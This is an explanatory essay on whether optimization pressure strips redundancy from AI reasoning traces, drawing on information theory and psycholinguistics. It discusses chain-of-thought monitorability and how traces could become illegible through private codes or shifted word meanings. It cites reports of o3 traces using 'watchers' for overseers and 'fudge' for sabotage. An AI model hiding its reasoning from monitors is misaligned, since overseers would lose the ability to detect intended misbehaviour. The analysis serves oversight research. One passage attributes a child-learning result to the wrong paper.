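# Whether Optimization Pressure Strips Redundancy from AI Reasoning Traces or Preserves It

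## Redundancy, reasoning traces and the pressure of training

Human languages use more words and letters than their messages need. In "two cats are sleeping", three words mark the plural, so a reader who missed one mark would lose nothing. This surplus, called redundancy, is the share of a message that a reader could predict from the rest. People and language models both guess the next word of a text far better than chance, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) points out that this means language is highly redundant.

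A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, including its redundancy. Reasoning models then go through a further stage of training in which they write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. This training rewards right answers, and a model can receive the full reward even if nobody reads the trace. People who leave out too much when they speak soon notice that their listeners are confused, but a trace has no audience except the model that wrote it. Does training then remove the redundancy or preserve it?

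The answer matters because people hope to oversee AI systems by reading their traces. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of some forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, argued that a system that reasons in human language gives its overseers a chance to spot an intent to misbehave. They warned that this chance may be fragile. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, call such monitoring an important part of the company's safety strategy. This monitoring depends on traces that somebody other than the model can follow.

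### Measuring what a reader could predict

Claude Shannon supplied the standard measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). It starts from surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability in its context. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word that the context makes certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has 3. Surprisal is the information that the word carries. The entropy of a source, *H*, is the average surprisal of what it produces:

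*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is highest when all *n* symbols are equally likely whatever came before, and it then equals log₂ *n*. Redundancy compares the actual figure with this maximum:

*R* = 1 − *H* / *H*max

One of Shannon's toy languages has three letters. After *a* comes *b* with probability 1/3 or *c* with probability 2/3, and after *b* or *c* always comes *a*, as in *abacacab*. The letter after an *a* carries 0.92 bits on average. The *a* that follows carries none, because a reader who knows the rule can predict it. Half the letters are *a*, so the entropy is 0.46 bits per letter. If the three letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the redundancy is 1 − 0.46/1.58, about 71%. A writer could leave out every *a*, and the reader could restore them all. This would halve the text's length without losing information and reduce its redundancy,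 still measured against three letters, to 42%.

This calculation assumes a reader who knows the rule. A reader who does not would find the full text less predictable and the shortened text even harder to interpret. Redundancy depends on the predictor, so a text can be highly redundant for one reader and have no redundancy that another could use.

Researchers can measure a trace's redundancy using a language model's probabilities or a cruder method. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) runs each response through a file-compression program and divides the compressed size by the original size, so a lower ratio means more repetition. Its own training method and a rival one produced responses of similar average length, but those from its own method were markedly less redundant by this measure, so length alone is a poor guide to redundancy. *How Much Thinking is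 Enough?* (2026) uses "redundancy" more loosely, to mean the share of a trace that consists of surplus steps, however they are worded.

*Language Learning as Codebreaking* (Futrell, 2025) distinguishes formal redundancy, where context makes the words or sounds predictable, from semantic redundancy, where context makes the meaning predictable. Some languages, for example, have a vowel harmony rule that allows only front vowels, those made at the front of the mouth, to follow a front vowel. A listener who knows the rule can predict something about the next vowel but learns nothing about what the speaker means. By contrast, a reader who sees "my favorite vegetable is" can predict much about the meaning of the next word, even if that word turns out to be unfamiliar.

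### How a model writes a trace, and how training changes it

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because sampling is random, the model can produce different attempts at the same question.

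The trace is whatever the model writes before its answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes its trace between a pair of tags, and anyone can read it. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that these traces follow a regular pattern. The model states the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches an interim solution, then reconsiders it, often several times, in passages that open with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Many later rounds only re-examine what earlier ones covered.

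Models write reasoning traces for much the same reason that people use scratch paper. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, because they lose track of the intermediate results, but it is easy on paper. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, has a similar limit on how much it can work out before each token. Korbak and colleagues explain that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written tokens.

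Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually full account of how it works on traces, using a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer, against the known result in mathematics or by running tests on code, and gave a point if it was right. (There was a second reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning and the answer in the proper tags.) The program then computed how far each attempt stood above or below its group:

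advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 have the proper format, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The training step then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Another term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

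This kind of reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is right. Apart from the tags, nothing in the trace is scored. But the update acts on the whole attempt, so a decisive line of algebra and an idle "hmm" in the same successful attempt both become more likely. Training distinguishes between them only over many attempts. If attempts with "hmm" succeed as often as attempts without it, the increases and decreases in the word's probability cancel on average, and training has no systematic effect on it.

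Developers who want shorter traces can add a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the number of tokens grows. R1-Zero's training had no such penalty, only a limit of 32,768 tokens that later rose to 65,536. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, while its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also became hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese, so traces can lose readability without getting shorter.

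### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow the trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Bad reasoning can score 4 if it is easy to follow. Coverage, which they grade separately, is whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer.

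A trace is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that determined the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, and the model picks B because of that remark but then writes a tidy argument from the subject matter. The trace is legible but unfaithful, because it leaves out the remark. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can yet determine a model's reasons from its internal computation.

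Monitorability is how well an overseer, human or machine, can predict or detect some behaviour from the trace. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues stress that it depends on both the text and the monitor's ability to use it. For example, a monitor that cannot process French cannot use a faithful trace written in French. They measure monitorability by multiplying the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly passes, so random guessing scores 0.25 and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. They do not require the trace to be faithful, because a partial account of the model's reasons may still reveal the behaviour.

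In practice, a trace can have one of these properties without the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model look for security flaws in code, then suppressed a pattern in its internal activity that went with the written claim to have found a flaw. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written claim had some connection with the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace and the correct answer, graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, when calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. In one case, all three models accepted a fluent explanation of a memory error that could not occur.

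### One step of arithmetic in five versions

Training could change a trace in several ways, and the phrase "the model's reasoning is getting compressed" does not distinguish between them. The table shows the working for 17 × 24 in five forms. Each number counts as one word, and the entries in the last column are based on how an ordinary English reader would see each form.

| Version | Text | Words | Redundancy lost |
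|---|---|---|---|
| Full English | To multiply 17 by 24, split 24 into 20 and 4. Then 17 times 20 is 340, and 17 times 4 is 68. Adding 340 and 68 gives 408. | 29 | None |
| Telegraphic | 17 times 24. Split 20, 4. 17 times 20, 340. 17 times 4, 68. Sum 408. | 16 | Much of the formal |
| Step left out | To multiply 17 by 24, split 24 into 20 and 4. Adding the two products gives 408. | 17 | Semantic |
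| Private code | 17 plum 24 heron otter kite. | 6 | Formal and semantic |
| Shifted meanings | To divide 17 by 24, merge 24 into 20 and 4. Then 17 over 20 is 340, and 17 over 4 is 68. Subtracting 340 and 68 gives 408. | 29 | Semantic |

Telegraphic shortening drops words that a reader can restore but keeps the reasoning steps and the ordinary meanings of the words that remain. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that models under pressure to be brief during training wrote fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and returned to more ordinary sentences once the pressure ended.

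The version with a step left out is almost exactly as long as the telegraphic one, so a word count would not tell them apart. Its English is still fluent, but it omits 340 and 68. Those numbers are redundant for a perfect calculator, since they follow from 17 and 24 and have a surprisal of zero. But anyone who cannot do the whole product at once needs to write them down, and that may well be true of a model. Emmons and colleagues produced the same contrast on a larger scale when they deliberately damaged good traces. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high, while scrambling the text with encodings made legibility fall sharply.

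A private code is a systematic use of tokens that the model can interpret and people cannot. Here "plum" means "multiply by splitting the second number", and the three animals and toys stand for 340, 68 and 408, so the text contains every step for a reader who has the key. A code can also be as long as ordinary text. If someone consistently replaced each word of the full English version with an invented one, the text would keep its length and its statistical patterns, and therefore its formal redundancy, but no outsider could read it. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) describes a similar but harmless method, which gives a model a single new token for each stock phrase that recurs in its reasoning. The steps remain, and the developers can still read them because they know what each new token stands for.

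The last version uses only English words and keeps the original's sentence patterns, so a compression program would find about as much repetition in it as in the original. But the surrounding words now lead a reader to the wrong meaning. A reader can catch the error here because 17 over 20 is plainly not 340, but a sentence about people or plans can't be checked this way. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen's essay on traces from OpenAI's model o3, mentions "watchers" apparently used for human overseers and "fudge" for sabotage. Language drift is the gradual departure of a model's wording or word meanings from human usage, whether or not the text gets shorter, and it could eventually produce a version like this one.

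### Two simple answers

Andresen argues from the history of English that training strips reasoning traces of whatever earns no reward. Speakers take shortcuts, but not too many, because children, customers and lovers have to understand them. A trace has no such audience, human readability doesn't raise the score, and the redundancy of English wastes tokens.

The argument that optimization strips redundancy from reasoning traces holds only if training penalizes unnecessary tokens. A length penalty does this, but a pure outcome reward does not, and R1-Zero's traces grew longer under such a reward. Wording can also change without becoming more efficient. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists drift from random noise in training updates as one source of change, alongside limits on length and indirect pressure on the trace.

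The other answer is that redundancy survives because it is useful. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so what the model has already written affects what it does next. If full sentences and repeated results help the model keep track of its progress, or if "wait" tends to trigger a useful check, then attempts that contain them will succeed more often, and training on an outcome reward will preserve them even though nobody intended it to.

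Korbak and colleagues attribute the readable English in traces to a strong "natural language prior", the tendency towards human-like wording that models acquire from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Redundancy could persist because of that tendency alone, without improving the answers, if training does not discourage it. Readable English is therefore not enough to establish the second view. Testing whether the redundancy is useful requires changing the pressure in training, or the tokens in a trace, and checking whether the answers get worse.

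## How human languages use redundancy against noise and limited processing

Speakers often leave out words that their listeners can guess, yet languages remain highly redundant. Linguists have two main explanations, that redundancy protects messages against noise and that it keeps speech within the limits of what people can produce and understand. Redundancy may also make languages easier to learn.

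### How predictable English is

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used human guessers to measure the redundancy of English. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Accounting for character frequencies lowered this to 4.03 bits, and accounting for the frequencies of pairs lowered it to 3.32. Shannon had no frequency tables for sequences longer than three letters, so he relied on fluent speakers, who know the longer patterns without having counted them.

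In Shannon's game, a person sees the beginning of a passage and guesses the next character until the guess is right, then moves on to the one after. In one passage of 102 characters, the guesser was right first time on 79 and needed more than five guesses on only eight. Shannon then imagined giving the list of guess counts to the guesser's identical twin, who would make exactly the same guesses in the same situation. The twin could reconstruct the whole passage from the list, so the list contains the same information as the text. Because most of its entries are 1, it can't contain much per character. If *q*ᵢ is the share of characters that took *i* guesses, the entropy *H* of the text lies between two limits:

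Σ *i* (*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i* ≤ *H* ≤ −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

With 100 letters of context, the guesser named the next letter correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 samples, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. These bounds imply a redundancy between 73% and 87%. Shannon's round figure was 75%.

Guess counts show how a person ranks the possible next characters but not how confident the person is. To measure confidence too, Cover and King had people bet on the next character in a 1978 study. Players divided their money among all 27 characters, and the money on the right one was multiplied by 27. A player who always put half the money on the right character would multiply it by 13.5 at every step. The estimate is log₂ 27 minus the average base-2 logarithm of this growth factor, which here is 4.75 − 3.75, or 1 bit per character. Poor betting makes a text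 look less predictable than it is, so each player's result is an upper limit. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that twelve players betting on the book Shannon had used scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits. Two players betting on longer passages from another book scored 1.26 and 1.30.

These experiments were small, and Shannon's only guesser was his wife. Ren and colleagues repeated the guessing game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper limit they measured directly was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character. Extrapolating to unlimited context, they estimated 1.22 bits, a redundancy of 74%.

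Language models can do the same prediction task with far more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, computed the surprisal of real text under four models. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's limits, but for web pages surprisal was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Spelling rules and most grammar apply over much shorter distances, so part of the redundancy probably comes from a text's topic, its recurring names and how its parts fit together. Poems were harder to predict, and their surprisal seemed to level off.

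### Grammar that repeats what the words already convey

An entropy estimate measures how much redundancy a language has, but not what purpose it serves. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, studied the redundancy of grammatical cues that show who is doing what to whom. In "the dog chewed the bone", English word order identifies the dog as the one chewing. Russian would use case endings, which mark a noun's role in the sentence. Either cue is redundant here, because the meanings of the words already make it clear that the dog is doing the chewing.

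To find out how often this happens, the researchers took sentences from ordinary text and reduced each to a verb and two nouns. They removed the endings that would show which noun was doing the action, shuffled the nouns and asked people to identify the one doing it. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers 87%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A neural network trained on a similar task reached a median of 87% across 30 languages, although its input included the endings in languages with case.

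Mahowald and colleagues conclude that speakers need grammar to identify the doer in at most 10–15% of such sentences. That may be too low for the sentences they tested, because the scores include lucky guesses. If people either knew the answer or tossed a coin, a score of 89% would mean that they knew it only 78% of the time. The estimate may also be too high, because participants had no surrounding text to help them and the main test excluded sentences with pronouns, which made up 85% of the English sample. The form of a pronoun, such as "I" or "me", often identifies the doer, and including pronouns raised the estimated redundancy of English word order to about 95%.

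Why, then, do speakers keep to the order even when nobody needs it? Mahowald and colleagues argue that word order can convey a surprising message only if speakers also follow it in unsurprising ones. Suppose that dogs bite men 99 times for every time a man bites a dog, and that speakers put the biter first in only 70% of sentences. A listener who hears "man bit dog" has to compare two possibilities:

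- the man did the biting: 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007
- the dog did the biting: 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297

The listener should conclude with 98% confidence that the dog bit the man. But if speakers always put the biter first, the sentence can only mean that the man bit the dog. Listeners can rely on this rule in the few sentences that need it because speakers also follow it in the thousands where it adds no information.

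Case marking can be more selective. Spanish speakers put *a* before an object that is a specific person but not before most other objects, and listeners can still rely on it. Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport (2012) found that learners make a language more selective in this way. They taught people small invented languages with flexible word order and optional case endings, which appeared equally often whether it was easy or hard to guess who did what to whom. When the learners described scenes themselves, they used the endings more often where the roles were hard to guess and the redundancy was most likely to prevent a misunderstanding, such as when the object was a person rather than a thing. The languages were tiny and the lessons lasted only a few days, but the learners could not have copied this pattern from what they had heard.

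### Recovering a message from noise

Shannon's 1948 theory also covers messages that arrive damaged. If a message contains some redundancy, the receiver can use the intact parts to repair the rest. In conversation the damage can come from a slip of the tongue, other people talking in a café or a lapse of attention, as *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) explains. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) helped to develop this into an account of how people understand sentences, known as the noisy-channel account. A listener weighs how likely each possible message was in the first place against how likely it was to come out as the words heard:

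P(intended | heard) ∝ P(heard | intended) × P(intended)

Suppose a speaker in a noisy room says "The gifts for the kids are hidden under the bed", and the listener misses the *s* in "gifts". The table uses made-up probabilities to compare this sentence with one whose verb has the same form for singular and plural.

| Heard | Possible original | Probability beforehand | Probability of hearing it this way | Probability afterwards |
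|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The gift for the kids are hidden" | gifts … are | 0.6 | 0.05 | 94% |
| "The gift for the kids are hidden" | gift … is | 0.4 | 0.005 | 6% |
| "The gift for the kids might be hidden" | gifts … might be | 0.6 | 0.05 | 7% |
| "The gift for the kids might be hidden" | gift … might be | 0.4 | about 1 | 93% |

When the listener hears "gifts" clearly, "are" adds nothing about the number of gifts. When the *s* is lost, "are" raises the probability of the right interpretation from 7% to 94%. Speakers can't know which sounds their listeners will miss, so they have to make the verb agree every time, even when the listener doesn't need it.

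Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, tested whether people reason this way. They gave about 220 people written sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed" and asked them to restore what the writer had meant. Unlike in the noisy room, the likely error here is in the verb, because writers get the verb wrong more often than they drop the plural from the noun. Participants mostly changed the verb, and did so more often when the noun made good sense as written, as in "The rug under the chairs are handmade", since several chairs can stand on one rug.

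A statistical model predicted the corrections better when it included both the plausibility of each message and the likelihood of each error than when it included only one of them. The error rates that Qian and Levy inferred from the corrections broadly matched those in experiments on speaking and writing. A preference for the smallest repair would not explain the corrections, because adding one letter to "gift" changes less than replacing "are" with "is".

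The evidence that people weigh these factors ideally is weaker. An ideal reasoner would use the prior probabilities unchanged, which means an exponent of 1 in the model. The best-fitting exponent was 4.1 when the probabilities came from human ratings, but 0.56 when they came from GPT-2, an early language model. People seemed to give plausibility too much weight by the first measure and too little by the second, so one or both measures may be inaccurate.

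Relying on context also causes mistakes. In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* (2021), listeners relied more on the rest of the sentence when there was more background noise, and reported a word that fitted it instead of the similar word that was spoken. Even without noise, people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. A missing "to" would explain the odd wording, so the noisy-channel account predicts this reading. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether people misunderstand such sentences or understand them correctly and go wrong only when they answer the experimenter's question.

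### Speaking and listening at a limited rate

The second explanation is that people can process only so much new information at a time, so speech would need some redundancy even without noise. Christiansen and Chater (2016) call the main constraint the now-or-never bottleneck. Memory for raw sound fades within a fraction of a second, and new sounds interfere with it. Listeners therefore have to turn sounds into words, and words into larger units of meaning, almost immediately or lose them. Predictable material makes this easier for listeners because they have partly prepared for it.

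*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* connects the redundancy of whole texts with limited memory. It uses a language model to divide 925 stories repeatedly into smaller parts, down to single words, and compares the results with a mathematical model that splits texts at random into at most *K* parts at each level. The best fit was *K* = 4, which is about the number of items that people can hold in mind at once. With *K* = 4, the random model has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), close to the 2.56 measured directly with a language model. Children's stories fitted best with a *K* of two or three, and poetry with six. This agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that memory limits cause the redundancy. The stories were also divided by a language model rather than a human reader.

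A more specific proposal, uniform information density, is that speakers try to spread information evenly, because a word that carries too much may overload the listener and one that carries almost none wastes time. Aylett and Turk (2004) argued similarly that speakers shorten predictable syllables and spend more time on unpredictable ones. Levy and Jaeger (2007) applied uniform information density to optional words such as "that" in "the book (that) you read".

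To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after "the book" the chance of a clause like "you read" is 1 in 16, so the clause carries 4 bits. Suppose also that 1 in 4 such clauses starts with "you", which adds another 2 bits. Without "that", the word "you" carries all 6 bits. With "that", the listener gets 4 bits from "that" and 2 from "you". (This ignores the small amount of information in the speaker's choice to include "that".) After "the best book", such a clause is much more likely, say 1 in 2. Now "you" carries only 3 bits without "that", so there is less information for "that" to spread out, and the hypothesis predicts that speakers will omit it more often. In recorded telephone conversations, Levy and Jaeger found that speakers did drop "that" more often when the clause was more predictable.

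On this account, a redundant word can be useful even if it adds no information, because it changes when the information arrives. But critics have questioned why spreading information evenly should help. Smith and Levy (2013) found that the time people take to read a word rises roughly in proportion to its surprisal. If so, 6 bits take about as long to process in one word as in two, and spreading them evenly saves no time. The hypothesis then depends either on noise, since missing a 6-bit word does more damage than missing a 3-bit word, or on processing effort that rises faster than surprisal. Meister and colleagues (2021) later found some evidence that reading time rises slightly faster than surprisal, which gives the argument from processing effort weak support.

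Another objection comes from comparing languages. Klafka and Yurovsky (2021), in *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages*, measured how information typically rises and falls over the course of a sentence. English roughly had the shape expected of an efficient code, but many languages did not. Defenders can reply that speakers even out information only as far as their grammar allows, which fits Klafka and Yurovsky's finding that the curves depended partly on features such as word order. This reply narrows the hypothesis, which may then explain why a speaker chooses one permitted sentence over another, but not why the grammar permits those sentences and not others.

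Languages look more alike when researchers measure information per second instead of per word. Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino (2019) compared 17 languages using recordings of native speakers reading translations of the same texts aloud. They multiplied the syllables spoken per second by an estimate of the information in each syllable. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation, reports that languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable but convey information at nearly the same rate, about 39 bits per second. At that rate, speakers would need almost 8 syllables a second in a language with 5 bits per syllable, and about 5 in a language with 8 bits.

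This is good evidence of a trade-off between speed and density, but the figure of 39 bits doesn't measure how much a listener learns, because the researchers estimated predictability from neighbouring syllables and a listener who follows the story can predict much more. The rate also depends on the speaker's skill. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* (2021) compared native and non-native speakers reading the same text in English, French and Spanish. Non-native speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the text, so they conveyed substantially less information per second. This suggests that the common rate reflects what fluent speakers and listeners can manage, but it doesn't show whether speaking or understanding limits the rate more.

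### The pressure to be brief

Redundancy costs time and effort, and speakers economise where the risk is low. They say "probly" for "probably", and in almost every language the most common words are short. The linguist George Zipf, who described this pattern in 1935, attributed it to speakers saving effort. Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Word forms—not just their lengths—are optimized for efficient communication*, argue that listeners' needs matter too. The chance that a listener identifies a word correctly is roughly

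P(word | sounds) ≈ P(word) / P(sounds)

A common word is probable to begin with, so it can consist of ordinary sounds and still be easy to recognise. A rare word needs a more distinctive form. Extra length usually makes a word more distinctive, and so do unusual sequences of sounds. Meylan and Griffiths estimate that the spelling of "depth" carries 17.9 bits of information and that of "ground" only 12.9, though "ground" is one letter longer. In large collections of text from 13 languages, a word's frequency nearly always correlated more strongly with its distinctiveness than with its length.

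Zipf's pattern alone can't prove that languages are efficient. A monkey hitting keys at random, including the space bar, would also type short words more often than long ones. If every key were equally likely, all the monkey's seven-letter words would be equally common. Meylan and Griffiths found that among real words with seven sounds, the more distinctive ones were rarer. This is evidence against the simplest random-typing explanation, but a monkey that favoured some keys could produce a similar pattern.

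It is also unclear whether word length depends on how common a word is overall or on how predictable it is in context. In *Experiments on predictability of word in context*, Manin (2006) asked people to guess words missing from poetry and prose. The missing word's surprisal rose linearly with its length, which would keep the flow of information fairly even. In 2011 Piantadosi and colleagues reported that a word's average surprisal in context predicts its length better than its frequency does. When Meylan and Griffiths repeated the comparison without names and acronyms, frequency was the better predictor.

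The balance between brevity and clarity may have shaped grammar too. *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication* (2020) compared the grammars of 51 languages with randomly constructed alternatives. It scored each grammar on how predictable its words were and how easily a reader could recover the structure of its sentences. Almost all the real grammars scored higher than their random counterparts.

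Kajikawa, Kubota and Oseki (2024), in *Is Structure Dependence Shaped for Efficient Communication?*, used similar scores to study what speakers leave out. English speakers can shorten "Mary called John and Mary praised John" to "Mary called and praised John" because "called" and "praised" play the same role in the sentence. The researchers built artificial languages that allowed this shortening, others that allowed none, and others that deleted every repeated word regardless of its role. They tried each version with 64 word orders and trained neural networks to predict the words and recover the structure. The languages that shortened sentences according to their structure were the most efficient overall. Repeating everything made sentences needlessly long, and deleting every repeated word ignored the structure a reader needs to work out who did what.

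## How redundancy makes languages learnable

Redundancy helps people who already know a language cope with noise and limits on processing. Children learn a language mostly by hearing other people use it, and redundancy can also help them guess what unfamiliar words mean.

### Learning as codebreaking

Futrell compares a language learner with a codebreaker who intercepts messages and tries to work out the key. The meanings speakers want to express, *M*, correspond to the original messages, and the forms they say or write, *S*, to the coded ones. The vocabulary and grammar together are the key, *K*, which pairs every meaning with its own form. The learner also has some context, *C*, such as a parent pointing at a ball, but never observes a meaning directly.

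Leakage, *L*, is the amount of information that one form gives the learner about the key, on average:

*L* = I[*S* : *K* | *C*]

The I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A learner who starts with H[*K*] bits of uncertainty about the language has to collect that many bits to identify it, so higher leakage means fewer examples. Futrell derives a simpler formula for leakage as follows:

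1. Mutual information is the difference between two uncertainties. Here they are the uncertainty about the next form for someone who doesn't know the language and for someone who does: *L* = H[*S* | *C*] − H[*S* | *C*, *K*].
2. Someone who knows the language can translate each form into one meaning and back. Being unsure what a speaker will say is then the same as being unsure what the speaker will mean: H[*S* | *C*, *K*] = H[*M* | *C*, *K*].
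3. What people want to say does not depend on which language they speak, so knowing the language doesn't help to predict it: H[*M* | *C*, *K*] = H[*M* | *C*].

Putting these together gives

*L* = H[*S* | *C*] − H[*M* | *C*]

A language is therefore learnable to the extent that its meanings are easier to predict than its forms. (If the context consists of earlier words, the third step fails, because those words help only a learner who already understands some of them.)

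Suppose a speaker tosses a coin out of sight and reports each result as "a" or "b". The learner knows how often the coin lands heads but not which word means heads, so there is 1 bit to learn. Before the first word, "a" and "b" seem equally likely, so H[*S*] is also 1 bit.

| Chance of heads | H[*S*] | H[*M*] | Leakage of the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
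| 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the first word is "a", then "a" means heads with a probability of 90%, and a few more words will make the learner almost certain which word means heads. With a fair coin, "a" and "b" are equally common whichever word means heads, so the learner could never find out by listening alone. Seeing the coin would solve the problem at once, because H[*M* | *C*] would then be 0.

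Futrell simulated ideal learners in a world of three coins, whose eight possible outcomes corresponded to eight three-letter strings. There are 40,320 ways to pair the outcomes with the strings, so finding the right pairing takes 15.3 bits of information. By the formula, the first string provides about 0.2 bits if the coins are nearly fair and 1.7 bits if they are strongly biased. Later strings provide no more than the first, so a learner would need at least 9 strings with the biased coins and about 90 with the nearly fair ones. As expected, the simulated learners learned faster when the coins were more biased.

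### Why a compressed code is hard to learn

Removing all redundancy makes a code as hard to break as possible. Huffman coding, a standard method of compression, gives short strings to common messages and long strings to rare ones. Suppose messages A, B, C and D have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Two optimal codes for them are 0, 10, 110, 111 and 1, 01, 001, 000. With either code, the output looks like a series of fair coin tosses. An eavesdropper who intercepts 0111 could read it as AD in the first code or BAA in the second, and both readings have a probability of 1/16. If nothing marks where one message ends and the next begins, the eavesdropper can't work out which code the sender is using, however much text they intercept. The leakage is zero, which Futrell relates to perfect secrecy in cryptography.

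Ordinary language is easier to decipher. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes reads messages in which drawings of dancing men stand for letters. He starts by assuming that the most common figure is E, which works because English uses some letters much more than others.

The leakage formula also separates semantic redundancy from formal redundancy. Semantic redundancy lowers H[*M* | *C*], the term the formula subtracts, and so raises leakage. Formal redundancy lowers H[*S* | *C*], which is the most a form can leak. If the speaker in the coin example added "z" after every word, the text would be more redundant, but a learner who had noticed the habit would learn nothing from the "z". This holds for an ideal learner who hears everything perfectly. A real learner might use the "z" to tell where each word ends.

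Real learners also forget. If a learner misses the context with probability *e*, leakage changes by

*e* × (I[*S* : *C*] − I[*M* : *C*])

so it falls to the extent that the context would have helped to predict the meaning. With a fair coin that the learner sees only half the time, for example, leakage drops from 1 bit to 0.5. The same applies to context within a sentence. A learner who has lost track of how a sentence began can't use the beginning to interpret the end, so clues are more useful when they are close together.

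To test this, Futrell simulated languages that described two coins in four letters, mentioning each coin twice. For heads followed by tails, one language used "aabb", with the copies side by side, and another used "abab". Each string had a 90% chance of breaking at each letter, so the learners received only fragments. They learned the "aabb" language faster. Learners with imperfect memory also found languages easier when each letter stood for one coin than when only the whole string had a meaning. With perfect memory, they found both kinds equally easy.

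These results don't establish that grammar itself has to repeat information. Meanings can be predictable because adults talk to children about what is in front of them. Futrell also compared two ways of arranging doubled letters but didn't compare doubled letters with single ones. Doubling gives the learner more to work out. There are 24 ways to pair four meanings with the four possible two-letter strings, but 43,680 ways to give them different four-letter strings.

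### Do extra markers help people learn?

In *Redundancy can benefit learning*, Tal and Arnon (2022) tested whether a redundant marker is worth this burden. They taught Hebrew-speaking adults and children aged seven to nine a language made from six Hebrew nouns and two Hebrew verbs. Every sentence put the object first, then the subject, then the verb, so word order alone showed who did what to whom. Half the learners heard a version that also marked the object with *-pazz*.

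In *Redundancy can hinder adult L2 grammar learning* (Kenanidis, Llompart and colleagues, 2024), the children who had to learn the extra marker understood the sentences better. They scored 91% on choosing the right picture, compared with 65% for children who learned without it. Adults did well with both versions, and their scores did not differ significantly between the two. This doesn't prove that only children benefit, since adults who already score close to 100% have little room to improve.

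Kenanidis and colleagues found the opposite with English-speaking adults. All the words in their experiment's language were invented, and the verb came first, then the object, then the subject. One group also heard the ending *-i* on subjects and *-o* on objects. In the last part of the test, this group chose the right scene 62.7% of the time, compared with 77% for a group that heard no endings. A third group heard *-pazz* on objects instead and scored 76.4%. So *-pazz*, which was easy to notice, did little or no harm but didn't help. In Tal and Arnon's experiment, *-pazz* was the only completely new word, which may have made it unusually easy to learn.

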